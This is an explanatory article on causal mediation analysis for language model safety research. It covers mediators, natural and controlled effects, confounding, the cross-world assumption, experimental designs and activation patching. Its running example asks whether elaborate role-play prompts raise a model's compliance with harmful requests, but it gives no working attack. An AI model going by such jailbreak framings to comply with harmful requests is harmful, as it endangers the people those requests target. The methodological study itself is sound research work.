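# Mediation claims in studies of language model safety: what the evidence can support

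## What a mediation claim says and what it takes to support one

In statistics, a mediator is a variable through which a cause produces some or all of its effect. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) gives an early example from farming trials, taken from the statistician William Cochran. Soil fumigants raised the yield of oats, and researchers wanted to know whether they did so by killing the eelworms that attack the crop. A randomised trial can show that fumigants raise yields, but showing that they do so by killing eelworms takes further assumptions or a different trial.

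Studies of language model safety make claims of the same form, such as that a model complied with a harmful request because it reasoned for longer, or refused because some internal pattern was active. A language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Software then picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Because of this random selection, called sampling, the same prompt can lead to different answers. While processing text, the model computes large arrays of intermediate numbers called activations. Many models also write a stretch of reasoning text before they answer. Activations and reasoning text both arise after the prompt and before the answer, so both are candidate mediators.

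Suppose that a team sends a model a set of harmful requests, each in two versions. The plain version asks in one sentence, and the elaborate version wraps the request in a long scenario with roles and instructions. The elaborate prompts lead to longer reasoning and to more harmful compliance. The team concludes that elaborate prompts work because they make the model reason for longer. That conclusion can run together three separate claims:

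- Reasoning length predicts compliance.
- Changing the reasoning length changes compliance.
- The elaborate prompt changes compliance by changing the reasoning length.

Only the last is a claim of mediation. Reasoning length can predict compliance without affecting it, for instance if ambiguous requests lead to both longer reasoning and more compliance. Length can also affect compliance without mediating the effect of elaborate prompts. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, point out that changing a mediator while holding the treatment fixed can change the outcome even when the treatment doesn't affect the mediator. Forcing a model to reason at length may well increase compliance, but length may explain none of the elaborate prompts' effect if those prompts don't change it.

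Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, stress that statistical analysis generally cannot distinguish a mediator from a confounder (a common cause of two other variables). Researchers have to assign these roles beforehand, using their knowledge of the subject. With language models, time order helps because the reasoning comes before the answer, but a variable that comes between two others need not transmit any of the effect of one on the other.

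### Potential outcomes and four effects

X is 1 for the elaborate prompt and 0 for the plain one, M is 1 for long reasoning and 0 for short, and Y is 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. M(x) is the reasoning length that would follow prompt version x, and Y(x, m) is the answer that would follow if the prompt were version x and the reasoning had length m. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. A case is one request together with the random draws of one run. Each potential outcome has a value for every case, but a researcher sees only those for the treatment the case received. E is the average over cases, and the effects are as follows.

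| Effect | Definition | Meaning in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | TE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | The prompt changes and everything after it follows |
| Natural indirect effect | NIE(x) = E[Y(x, M(1)) − Y(x, M(0))] | The prompt stays at version x; the reasoning moves from its length under the plain prompt to its length under the elaborate one |
| Natural direct effect | NDE(x) = E[Y(1, M(x)) − Y(0, M(x))] | The prompt changes; each case keeps the reasoning length it would have under version x |
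| Controlled direct effect | CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] | The prompt changes; every case has reasoning of length m |

Imai and colleagues note that the notation Y(x, m) also assumes that the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how that value came about. This assumption may fail for reasoning text, because a short chain of reasoning padded to 2,000 words may not affect the answer the way 2,000 words of the model's own reasoning would.

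The total effect splits into an indirect and a direct part once one adds and subtracts the same hybrid term, Y(1, M(0)):

TE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] = NIE(1) + NDE(0)

Using Y(0, M(1)) as the hybrid gives TE = NIE(0) + NDE(1). The two splits can disagree completely. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if a doctor gives him a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only if he has taken aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for him. He recovers if he is given the drug and not otherwise, so the total effect is 1. If aspirin is held at its untreated level, the drug does nothing, so NDE(0) = 0 and NIE(1) = 1, and the whole effect is indirect. If aspirin is held at its treated level, the drug works, so NDE(1) = 1 and NIE(0) = 0, and the whole effect is direct.

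Both accounts are correct, because the drug and the aspirin work only together, and one split counts their joint effect as direct while the other counts it as indirect. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, describe a finer division that reports the interaction as a separate term. For this patient, the direct and indirect terms would both be 0 and the interaction would be 1. A study that attributes part of an effect to a mediator therefore has to state which reference value it used.

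The controlled direct effect is useful for a more practical question. Schuler and colleagues relay the example of a campaign against childhood burns, which works partly by persuading parents to turn down their water heaters. A new ordinance will cap heaters at 120°F, and city officials want to know how much the campaign would still reduce burns. For a language model, the equivalent question is whether elaborate prompts would still raise compliance if the developer fixed the length of the reasoning. There is no controlled indirect effect, because no setting of the mediator blocks the direct path. Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect yields an indirect effect if the treatment and mediator do not interact, but not in general.

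Most of the difficulty with natural effects comes from Y(1, M(0)), the answer to an elaborate prompt when the reasoning has the length it would have had under the plain prompt. Researchers can't observe this quantity in a human subject, because they would have to leave the person untreated to learn M(0) and treat the same person to see the outcome under treatment. Pearl, following work by James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992, observes that one would have to test the same people twice, and that comparing two different groups is not enough, however carefully they are randomised. The problem is easier with a language model, because researchers can run it again from the same starting point, and some experiments set the mediator directly. Researchers lose this advantage if they only record how long the model reasoned.

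### Three regressions and the mediation formula

For decades most researchers tested for mediation with a recipe that the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published in 1986. Schuler and colleagues put its citations at nearly 125,000. The recipe uses three linear regressions, in which the ε terms stand for everything the equations leave out:

Y = α₁ + β₁X + ε₁

M = α₂ + β₂X + ε₂

Y = α₃ + β₃X + γM + ε₃

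The researcher checks that β₁, β₂ and γ all differ from zero, then reads the product β₂γ as the indirect effect and β₃ as the direct effect. The reasoning is that the treatment changes the mediator by β₂, and each unit of change in the mediator changes the outcome by γ. Substituting the equation for M into the last equation gives β₁ = β₃ + β₂γ, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

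Imai and colleagues show that the check on β₁ is superfluous, since an indirect effect can cancel a direct one and leave a total of zero. The product β₂γ, for its part, has a causal meaning only under assumptions that the regressions do not test. One of them is that treatment and mediator do not interact. If the last equation needs an extra term κXM, the indirect effect becomes β₂(γ + κx), which differs between the plain and the elaborate prompt. That is easy to repair. The harder assumption is sequential ignorability. With C for characteristics of the case that precede the treatment, and ⟂ for statistical independence, it consists of two conditions:

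{Y(x′, m), M(x)} ⟂ X, given C

Y(x′, m) ⟂ M(x), given X = x and C

In words, the treatment is as good as random among cases with the same C, and the mediator is as good as random among cases with the same C and the same treatment. The analysis also requires positivity, which means that every mediator value in the comparison can occur under each treatment. If the elaborate prompt always produced long reasoning, the data would contain no outcomes for an elaborate prompt with short reasoning, which the analysis needs.

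When these conditions hold, the data determine both natural effects, whatever the shape of the relationships. Within a group of cases that share the same C,

NIE(x) = Σₘ E[Y | X = x, M = m] × {P(M = m | X = 1) − P(M = m | X = 0)}

NDE(x) = Σₘ {E[Y | X = 1, M = m] − E[Y | X = 0, M = m]} × P(M = m | X = x)

and averaging over the groups gives the effect for all cases. This is the mediation formula. To compute the indirect effect, one takes the compliance rate observed at each reasoning length under a single prompt version, and weights it by how much more common that length is under the elaborate prompt than under the plain one.

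Pearl derived the same expressions from slightly different conditions, which *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) sets out. The measured characteristics must account for all confounding between treatment and outcome, between mediator and outcome, and between treatment and mediator. In addition, Y(x, m) must be independent of M(x′) even where x and x′ differ. This last condition is called the cross-world assumption because it links what would happen under one treatment to what would happen under another. The conditions of Imai and colleagues also include it, though less visibly, because x′ in their condition on the mediator may differ from x. Usage of the term "sequential ignorability" varies. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses it only for the absence of confounding for treatment and mediator, and treats the cross-world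 assumption separately.

### Why randomising the prompt is not enough

Random assignment of X satisfies the condition on the treatment but does not guarantee the condition on the mediator, because the length of the reasoning still depends on other parts of the request.

The same gap appears in a 1997 experiment by Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley, which Imai and colleagues reanalyse. The experimenters randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two news reports on a Ku Klux Klan rally, one presenting the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public order report placed more weight on public order (5.43 against 4.75 on average) and tolerated the Klan's speeches and rallies less (2.59 against 3.13). The regression method attributes −0.51 of the −0.54 point difference in tolerance to the change in attitude. But the experimenters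 measured the students' attitudes without randomising them. Conservative students may care more about public order and also be more tolerant of the Klan, whichever report they watch.

An invented example shows how much such a hidden trait can distort a mediation estimate. Let U = 1 if a request is ambiguous and U = 0 if it is clearly harmful, with half of the requests in each group. Under the plain prompt, long reasoning occurs with probability 0.1 for clear requests and 0.7 for ambiguous ones. The elaborate prompt raises these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.9. The model complies with clear requests with probability 0.1 and with ambiguous ones with probability 0.9, regardless of the prompt or the length of the reasoning. Neither X nor M affects compliance, so every effect in the table of definitions is zero.

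A researcher who assigns the prompts at random and does not record U will see this:

| | Plain prompt | Elaborate prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with long reasoning | 40% | 60% |
| Compliance after long reasoning | 80% | 70% |
| Compliance after short reasoning | 30% | 20% |
| Compliance overall | 50% | 50% |

The 80% arises as follows. Under the plain prompt, ambiguous requests with long reasoning make up 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of all cases, and clear requests with long reasoning make up 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. So 87.5% of the cases with long reasoning are ambiguous, and their compliance rate is 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.80. The other entries follow in the same way. Putting them into the mediation formula gives

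NIE(0) = 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) + 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.6) = +0.10

NDE(0) = (0.7 − 0.8) × 0.4 + (0.2 − 0.3) × 0.6 = −0.10

The formula gives an indirect effect of +10 points and a direct effect of −10 points with either reference value. The three regressions give the same effects, with β₂ = 0.2, γ = 0.5 and β₃ = −0.1. These estimates are wrong, and collecting more data would make them more precise without correcting them.

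Here the total effect of zero might at least make a reader suspicious, but a small change to the example removes that warning sign. If the elaborate prompt directly adds 10 points to compliance for every request, the rates under it become 0.2 and 1.0. Compliance under the elaborate prompt is then 80% after long reasoning and 30% after short, the same as under the plain prompt. The formula gives a total effect of +10 points, an indirect effect of +10 and a direct effect of zero. This looks like complete mediation, although the entire effect is direct.

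Measuring U solves the problem. Compliance is 90% in every cell among ambiguous requests and 10% in every cell among clear ones, so the formula gives zero within each group. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) explains that without U, the data only confine the effect to a range. In the original example, if we assume only that the prompts were randomly assigned, the four rows of the table are compatible with any NIE(1) from −50 to +50 points. Y(1, M(0)) is unobserved for every case whose reasoning length would change with the prompt, so it could be either compliance or refusal, and the table allows enough such cases for the average to reach either end of that range.

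### Confounders that the treatment affects, and the cross-world assumption

The ambiguity of a request exists before the prompt version is chosen, but the problem is worse when the treatment itself affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate this with a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. The researchers thought the workshops might reduce depression by helping people return to work. But workshops may also raise people's confidence in their abilities, which may both improve their chance of a job and lift their mood directly. Similarly, an elaborate prompt could lead a language model to represent the request as fiction, and that representation might affect both the length of the reasoning and the answer.

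Call this intermediate variable L. Ignoring L leaves the relationship between mediator and outcome confounded, just as ignoring U does. But recording L and adjusting for it is not enough to identify the natural effects. The hybrid Y(1, M(0)) depends on the value of L under the elaborate prompt through the path straight to the answer, and on the value of L under the plain prompt through the path to the reasoning. We observe only one of these values in each case, so the data do not show how the two are related. Imai and colleagues trace this result to a 2005 paper by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl. Robins proposed one way around the problem, which is to assume that the direct effect of the treatment is the same at every value of the mediator, but other statisticians have found this assumption unrealistic in many applications.

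Estimating a controlled direct effect requires fewer assumptions. According to Schuler and colleagues, there must be no unmeasured confounding between treatment and outcome or between mediator and outcome, but a measured L does not prevent estimation.

The cross-world assumption can also fail when there is no variable like L, and *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a practical example. A simple case with two equally common kinds of request shows what the assumption excludes. For requests about fiction, the elaborate prompt makes the reasoning long instead of short, but the model always refuses, whatever the length. For requests about code, the reasoning is short under both prompts, but forcing it to be long would make the model comply instead of refusing.

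Multiplying the results of two flawless experiments on these requests can still give the wrong indirect effect. Suppose one experiment randomises the prompt and shows that the elaborate version lengthens the reasoning in half of all cases. The other randomises both prompt and length, and shows that long reasoning produces compliance in half of all cases. The product is an indirect effect of 25 percentage points, but the true effect is zero if the prompt lengthens the reasoning in exactly the cases where length does not affect the answer. In symbols, Y(0, m) and M(1) are not independent.

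In this toy case, an alert experimenter would find a clue, since naturally long reasoning under the elaborate prompt never precedes compliance, whereas forced long reasoning often does. Other cases may offer no such clue. Cinelli and colleagues state that, in general, randomisation cannot enforce the cross-world assumption and no data can refute it. The assumption remains in dispute, and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) describes it as the most controversial of the ignorability assumptions.

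Some statisticians avoid the cross-world assumption by estimating a different quantity, the interventional indirect effect. It is defined by giving each case a random draw from the distribution of mediator values under each treatment, instead of the case's own value. The formulas then hold without that assumption, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes, and the effect can still be estimated when L is measured, though with a modified formula. For the fiction and code requests, the interventional indirect effect is 25 points. This correctly predicts what would happen if somebody reassigned reasoning lengths at random, but it does not explain how elaborate prompts work.

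*On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) turns this into a formal test: a measure of the indirect effect should be zero if no individual has a path from treatment through mediator to outcome. The natural indirect effect always passes this test, but the interventional indirect effect passes only under extra assumptions. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) therefore warns against interpreting the interventional effect mechanistically when those assumptions fail.

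Another approach, which Breum and colleagues present alongside natural effects, splits the treatment into a component that acts only through the mediator and a component that acts only by other routes. A prompt would need one ingredient that only lengthens the reasoning and another that doesn't change its length. Whether such ingredients exist depends on the particular prompt, but if they do, a four-arm trial could, at least in principle, vary them separately and check the assumptions.

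### Selecting cases, measuring the mediator and reporting proportions

Researchers often restrict an analysis to certain outputs, such as runs in which the model wrote a full chain of reasoning or did not mention being tested. Anything that the treatment can change is a post-treatment variable, and sorting cases by it can make an effect appear where none exists. For example, in the table of ambiguous and clear requests, a researcher who keeps only the runs with long reasoning finds 80% compliance under the plain prompt and 70% under the elaborate one, and might report that elaborate prompts make the model safer when it reasons at length.

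Long reasoning has two causes, the prompt and the ambiguity of the request. Under the plain prompt, a run rarely gets long unless the request is ambiguous, so 87.5% of the long runs come from ambiguous requests, compared with 75% under the elaborate prompt. Comparing the long runs therefore compares groups with different shares of ambiguous requests, even though the original assignment was random. Schuler and colleagues call a variable with two causes a collider, and note that the bias arises whether the researcher stratifies by it in the analysis or uses it to select the sample.

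A sound comparison of this type would keep only the cases whose reasoning length is the same under both prompts. One run per case is not enough to identify them. There may also be very few of them if the mediator is length in words rather than a division into long and short.

Errors in measuring the mediator usually make the estimated indirect effect too small. Schuler and colleagues consider a mediator measured with a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in the measure reflects the mediator itself. In linear models, the estimated indirect effect is then about 20% too small, and the missing part is counted in the direct effect. If the true indirect and direct effects were 10 points each, the estimates would be roughly 8 and 12. For a single yes-or-no mediator with some wrong labels, the estimated indirect effect generally lies between zero and the true value.

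If a theory is about deliberation, a word count measures it with considerable error, even though the count itself is nearly exact. A classifier's labels for suspicion or hostile intent in a text also have considerable error. A small indirect effect may therefore mean only that the researchers measured the mediator poorly. Measurement error and confounding can also occur together and bias the estimate in opposite directions, but researchers can't assume that the two biases cancel out.

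Many studies summarise their result as the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. This figure lies between 0 and 100% only if the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. Pearl discusses a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also reduce it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. If the pill directly caused 12 cases per 10,000 women and prevented 10 by preventing pregnancies, the total effect would be 2 additional cases and the proportion mediated would be −500%. If it prevented 12, the total effect would be zero and the proportion would be undefined, even though the pill would still affect thrombosis through both pathways.

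The ratio is also unstable when the total effect is uncertain. In the Klan experiment, the ratio is 94% (−0.51 divided by −0.54), but the 95% confidence interval for the total effect includes zero, running from −1.21 to 0.13. Reporting the two effects separately, each with its confidence interval, avoids both problems.

### Sensitivity analysis

Since no data can confirm that a study has measured every confounder, statisticians ask how strong an unmeasured one would have to be to overturn the result. Cinelli and colleagues trace the method to the debate over smoking in the 1950s, when Ronald Fisher and others suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his co-authors calculated in 1959 that such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole association, a difference that most experts thought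 implausible.

For mediation, Imai and colleagues use a parameter ρ, the correlation between ε₂ and ε₃ in the regressions above. These are the leftover influences on the mediator and on the outcome. If sequential ignorability holds, ρ is zero. An unmeasured trait that raises both M and Y makes it positive, and a trait that raises one and lowers the other makes it negative. When the treatment is random and the linear model is right, the indirect effect for any given ρ is

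NIE = (β₂σ₁/σ₂) × {r − ρ√[(1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²)]}

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of ε₁ and ε₂, and r is the correlation between those two, which the researcher can compute from the data. The indirect effect vanishes exactly when ρ = r. A report can thus state how far ρ would have to lie from zero before the effect disappears or changes sign, and readers can judge whether a confounder of that strength is believable.

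In the Klan experiment, the estimated indirect effect stays negative unless ρ falls below −0.68, and its confidence interval includes zero when ρ is between −0.79 and −0.49. Political ideology, the most obvious possible confounder, probably moves ρ in the positive direction, since conservatism plausibly goes with both more concern for public order and more tolerance of the Klan. Confounding by ideology therefore seems fairly unlikely to change the sign of the effect.

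For the ambiguous and clear requests, r is 0.49. A sensitivity analysis would show that the indirect effect of +10 points disappears if ρ reaches 0.49. That is the true value of ρ in this example, but a reader who didn't know this might find the result reassuring. Researchers could not have learned the true value from the data, because Imai and colleagues prove that under their linear model, with only the treatment randomised, every value of ρ between −1 and 1 fits the observations equally well. Researchers have to judge which values are believable from their knowledge of the requests and the model. Imai and colleagues' method also covers only confounders that precede the treatment. For variables like L, which the prompt affects, researchers need other techniques. Schuler and colleagues list several, including Imai and Yamamoto's 2013 extension of the same approach.

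## Experimental designs for mediation, and what changes when the subject can be rerun

Sensitivity analysis cannot show whether a hidden confounder exists. When researchers can set the mediator, assigning its value at random is a better option, because a randomly assigned value has no hidden causes. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) compares five designs, four of which manipulate the mediator in some way.

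| Design | What the researchers do | What the data determine | Assumptions beyond random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single experiment | Randomise X, record M and Y | A range for the natural indirect effect | None |
| Parallel | Randomise X in one group of cases, and both X and M in another | A narrower range, or one value if X and M do not interact in any case | Setting M affects Y only through the value of M |
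| Crossover | Give each case one treatment, then the other with M held at its first value | One value | Setting M has no side effects, and the first round leaves no trace in the second |
| Parallel encouragement | As in the parallel design, but nudge M up or down instead of setting it | A range | The nudge affects Y only through M and never moves M the wrong way |
| Crossover encouragement | As in the crossover design, but nudge a random part of the cases towards their first value of M | One value, for the cases that the nudge can move | Those of the crossover and of the nudge together |

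The examples in the previous section were all single experiments. Imai and colleagues show that if the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, the range of indirect effects consistent with a single experiment always includes zero. Such an experiment cannot establish even the direction of an indirect effect without assumptions that the design does not justify.

### Multiplying two averages

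Many researchers try to establish a causal chain with two separate experiments, one on the effect of X on M and one on the effect of M on Y. For the requests about fiction and code, multiplying the two average effects of 0.5 gave 0.25, although the indirect effect was zero. The reason is a general fact about averages. Let a be the effect of X on M in one case and b the effect of M on Y in the same case. If M is a yes-or-no variable and does not interact with X, the indirect effect in that case is ab, and

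average of ab = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

For the fiction and code requests, the covariance was −0.25 because the prompt lengthened the reasoning only where length made no difference. Neither experiment measures this covariance.

The product of the two average effects can have the wrong sign, as Imai and colleagues point out. Suppose the elaborate prompt lengthens the reasoning for 40% of requests, and the longer reasoning leads the model to refuse when it would otherwise have complied. For the other 60%, the prompt does not change the length, but forcing the reasoning to be long would turn a refusal into compliance. The average effect of the prompt on length is +0.4, and the average effect of length on compliance is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. Their product is +0.08, which would mean that elaborate prompts raise compliance by 8 percentage points through longer reasoning,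 but in this example they lower it by 40 points.

Opposite reactions to the same treatment are common in human studies too. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Mechanisms*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, describes postcards that inform voters about corruption in their district. A voter who thought corruption was too severe to solve may learn that it is milder than she feared, while a voter who thought it was manageable may be alarmed.

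Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, treat such differences between subjects as one of three threats that remain when psychologists study mediators by experiment. The other two are that a manipulation aimed at one mediator may also change others, and that a manipulation often moves the mediator in only some subjects, so its results apply only to them. Bullock and colleagues still prefer experiments to mediation analyses of non-experimental data, which are likely to be biased, but they conclude that inference about mediators is far harder than earlier research suggested.

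### The parallel design

The parallel design also uses two experiments, but researchers subtract their results instead of multiplying them. They split the cases at random, vary only the treatment in one group, and vary both treatment and mediator in the other. The treatment-only group gives the total effect. The other group gives the controlled direct effect at each value of the mediator. If treatment and mediator do not interact, the controlled direct effect is the same at every value, and

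NIE = total effect − controlled direct effect

This gives the right answer for the fiction and code requests, where the difference is zero because the elaborate prompt changes no answers, whether length is fixed or allowed to vary with the prompt. It also gives the correct −40 points in the example with the wrong sign.

The condition on interactions has to hold in every individual case, though, and Imai and colleagues construct a population in which it holds only on average. In a version of their example adapted to prompts, switching from the plain prompt to the elaborate one makes short reasoning long for half of the requests and long reasoning short for the other half. With either prompt, the model complies only if the reasoning has the length that this prompt naturally produces for that request. When researchers don't intervene on length, the model always complies, so the total effect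 is zero. When they assign prompts and lengths at random, it complies half the time in every combination, so the average controlled direct effect is also zero. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives an indirect effect of zero. But NIE(1) is 100 percentage points, because keeping the elaborate prompt while using the reasoning length from the plain one would turn every compliance into a refusal.

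Researchers cannot check for interactions in individual cases, but they can check whether the mediator's average effect differs between treatments. It did in a 2006 experiment by Daria Knoch and colleagues, which resembles the interventions AI researchers make on networks. Participants played a game in which one person proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The experimenters used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region of the prefrontal cortex that brain imaging had linked to decisions about unfair offers. The disruption affected responses to unfair offers more than responses to fair ones. This suggests that the region and the fairness of the offer jointly influence behaviour, but it does not show that unfair offers lead to rejection by activating the region.

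If an interaction is likely, researchers can still report the total effect and the controlled direct effect. *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments* proposes this for surveys about political candidates. Voters may react to a candidate's race partly because they infer the candidate's party from it. Experimenters can tell a random subset of respondents that both candidates are Republicans. If race still matters to these respondents, inferences about party cannot be the whole explanation. A smaller effect of race in this group would be harder to interpret, because it could come from mediation or from an interaction between race and party.

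Without any assumption about interactions, the parallel design gives a range of possible values for the mediated effect. Imai and colleagues illustrate how wide this range can be with a simulation based on a study of attitudes to immigration. In that study, a negative news story with a picture of a Latino man raised the share of anxious readers from 33% to 60%, and opposition to immigration from 64% to 82%, compared with other versions of the story. They simulated a population that could have produced these figures and computed what researchers could learn from each design about the story's effect through anxiety.

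| | NIE(1) | NIE(0) |
|---|---|---|
| True value in the simulated population | 0.301 | −0.045 |
| Range from the single experiment | −0.175 to 0.825 | −0.642 to 0.359 |
| Range from the parallel design | 0.090 to 0.693 | −0.362 to 0.358 |
| Range from the parallel encouragement design | 0.026 to 0.718 | −0.403 to 0.359 |

So manipulating anxiety would have shown that NIE(1) is positive, which the single experiment could not show. But the range would still be about 60 points wide, even with unlimited data.

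### The crossover design and encouragement

The crossover design is meant to observe the missing hybrid outcome directly. Researchers first run a case with X = 0 and record M(0). They then give the same case X = 1, hold the mediator at the recorded value, and observe Y(1, M(0)). Subtracting the average of these outcomes from the average ordinary outcome under X = 1 gives NIE(1), without assumptions about interactions or independence across worlds. Cases that start with X = 1 give NIE(0) in the same way.

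With human subjects, the weak point is carryover. People remember the first round and may use it as a reference point for the second. Experimenters often randomise the order of the conditions in the hope that carryover will cancel out, but *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) describes this as often overly optimistic. Imai and colleagues show that if researchers allow for both carryover and side effects, the second round does not narrow the range obtained from the single experiment. Researchers can partly check for carryover by leaving the mediator alone for some cases in the second round. If there is no carryover, the average outcome of these cases should match that of cases that received the same treatment in the first round.

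One of their examples avoids most of these difficulties. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés with typically white or typically Black names, and the white names led to more invitations to interview. Researchers could measure how much race matters when qualifications stay as they are by taking real résumés from Black applicants, changing only the names, and sending the two versions to different employers chosen at random. The qualifications are the mediator, and they keep their actual values because changing the name on a résumé doesn't alter the rest of the text. In the published discussion of the paper by Imai and colleagues, the statistician Fabrizia Mealli thought their designs most convincing in settings like this, where the manipulation does not directly involve human beings.

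When researchers can't set the mediator directly, they can encourage a change in it. For example, psychologists raise anxiety by asking people to write about a frightening event in their lives. If they are studying how anxiety affects opinions on immigration, the task must affect those opinions only through anxiety. It also must not make anyone calmer, which is a real risk because writing about an emotion can relieve it. Instructing a language model to think carefully encourages it to reason for longer, but the instruction may also make the answer more cautious at any given length of reasoning.

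Encouragement is most informative about the cases that respond to it. Another discussant, Carlo Berzuini, asked whether these cases form a stable group, since a person who responds to a nudge today may not do so tomorrow. The same doubt applies to language models, because an instruction may lengthen the reasoning in one run of a prompt but not in the next.

### Running the same model twice

A frozen model, meaning one whose parameters no longer change, does not remember earlier runs unless someone puts them into its prompt. Researchers can therefore carry out the crossover design without carryover. For each request, they need four runs:

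1. Run the plain prompt, and record M(0) and the answer.
2. Run the elaborate prompt, and record M(1) and the answer.
3. Run the elaborate prompt with M(0) inserted, which gives Y(1, M(0)).
4. Run the plain prompt with M(1) inserted, which gives Y(0, M(1)).

If the insertion has no side effects, these runs give both natural indirect effects and both natural direct effects for each request. Researchers can then average the effects across requests, so they never have to multiply two averages. When the mediator consists of activations, AI researchers call the insertion activation patching. Researchers can check the procedure with a fifth run that inserts M(1) into the elaborate prompt, where it already occurs. The answer should stay the same, and if it changes, the procedure has an error.

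Sampling complicates this because a prompt produces a distribution of reasoning lengths, not a single M(0). If researchers take a length from one run of the plain prompt and impose it on an independent run of the elaborate prompt, they are estimating an interventional effect, with the mediator drawn from the distribution for that request. This improves on human studies, in which the drawn value usually comes from other people. For the fiction and code requests, drawing lengths separately for each request gives the correct answer of zero, while mixing them across requests gives 25 points.

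The same problem can occur within a single request. Suppose the first word of the reasoning, drawn at random, determines whether the model treats the request as fiction or as code. If everything else is as before, a fresh draw will sometimes impose a length from a fiction run on a code run, and the estimate will again be 25 points even though the natural indirect effect is zero. To recover the correct value, researchers have to pair runs that use the same random draws, which they can attempt by starting the random number generator from the same seed.

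Fresh draws are enough if the draws that shape the mediator affect the answer only through the mediator. This holds when the mediator is the complete reasoning text and the model draws the words of its answer independently. It can fail when the mediator is only a summary of the text, such as its length.

### Fresh and shared random draws

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, studies how much this choice matters for agents, which are systems that act in several steps, such as retrieving a document and then calling a tool. The test case is an artificial chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. The first three steps are an idle step, a retrieval and another idle step, and a fair coin sets the value of each. The final step executes the decision. It copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. The outcome is the average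 of the retrieval and execution values. In one run, the retrieval and the execution both have the value 1, so the outcome is 1. Redrawing one step of that run changes the expected outcome as follows.

| Step that is redrawn | Later steps use fresh draws | Later steps reuse their original draws | Later steps keep their original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
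| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh draws, the first idle step appears to matter as much as the retrieval, although it affects nothing. Rerunning the chain from that step gives the retrieval a new coin toss, so the outcome averages 0.5 instead of 1. Reusing the original draws removes this error. The last column gives the direct effect, which is half of the retrieval's total effect. The other half passes through the execution.

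Shared draws can also hide a step's effect. In about one run in ten, the execution does the opposite of the retrieval. If researchers change the retrieval in such a run and reuse the draws, the execution changes in the other direction and the outcome stays at 0.5. The total effect is zero because the direct effect, which has a size of 0.25, is canceled by an opposite effect of equal size through the execution. Mahale therefore warns against concluding from a zero in a single run that a step did nothing. In this chain, the cancellation is exact only because the retrieval and the execution have equal weight in the outcome.

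Using the same seed also does not guarantee that two runs choose the same words once their prompts differ. Typical sampling software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible next word and as long as that word's probability, then picks the word whose segment contains a random number. Suppose three words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after one prompt, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 after another. The same random number selects the same word in both runs only 60% of the time, because the first segment is shorter after the second prompt, which shifts the other two. A better procedure, called maximal coupling, chooses the two words jointly so that they agree as often as the probabilities permit, here 80% of the time.

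This gap can become very large with realistic vocabularies. Mahale compared pairs of artificial distributions for which agreement could reach at most 82%. With the simple method, agreement fell from 63% for a vocabulary of 32 words to 0.4% for one of 100,000. Maximal coupling always reached 82%, but the software must compute both distributions at every step.

The choice of method for pairing runs can change the natural effects themselves, as well as how efficiently they are estimated. The model's probabilities determine the distribution of fresh draws, but the sampler determines which draw under one prompt corresponds to which draw under another. Two teams with the same model and prompts could therefore obtain different natural effects, so they need to report how they paired their runs. Interventional effects don't depend on the pairing.

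Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses the most probable token (a word or piece of a word), does not make runs perfectly repeatable either. Mahale describes a test by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 such runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged because the computation depended slightly on how many other requests the server was processing. With software that removes this dependence, all 1,000 texts were the same. Researchers without such software should rerun unmodified prompts to measure how much the answers vary, and should not report any effect smaller than that variation.

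### Different versions of a mediator, side effects and unnatural values

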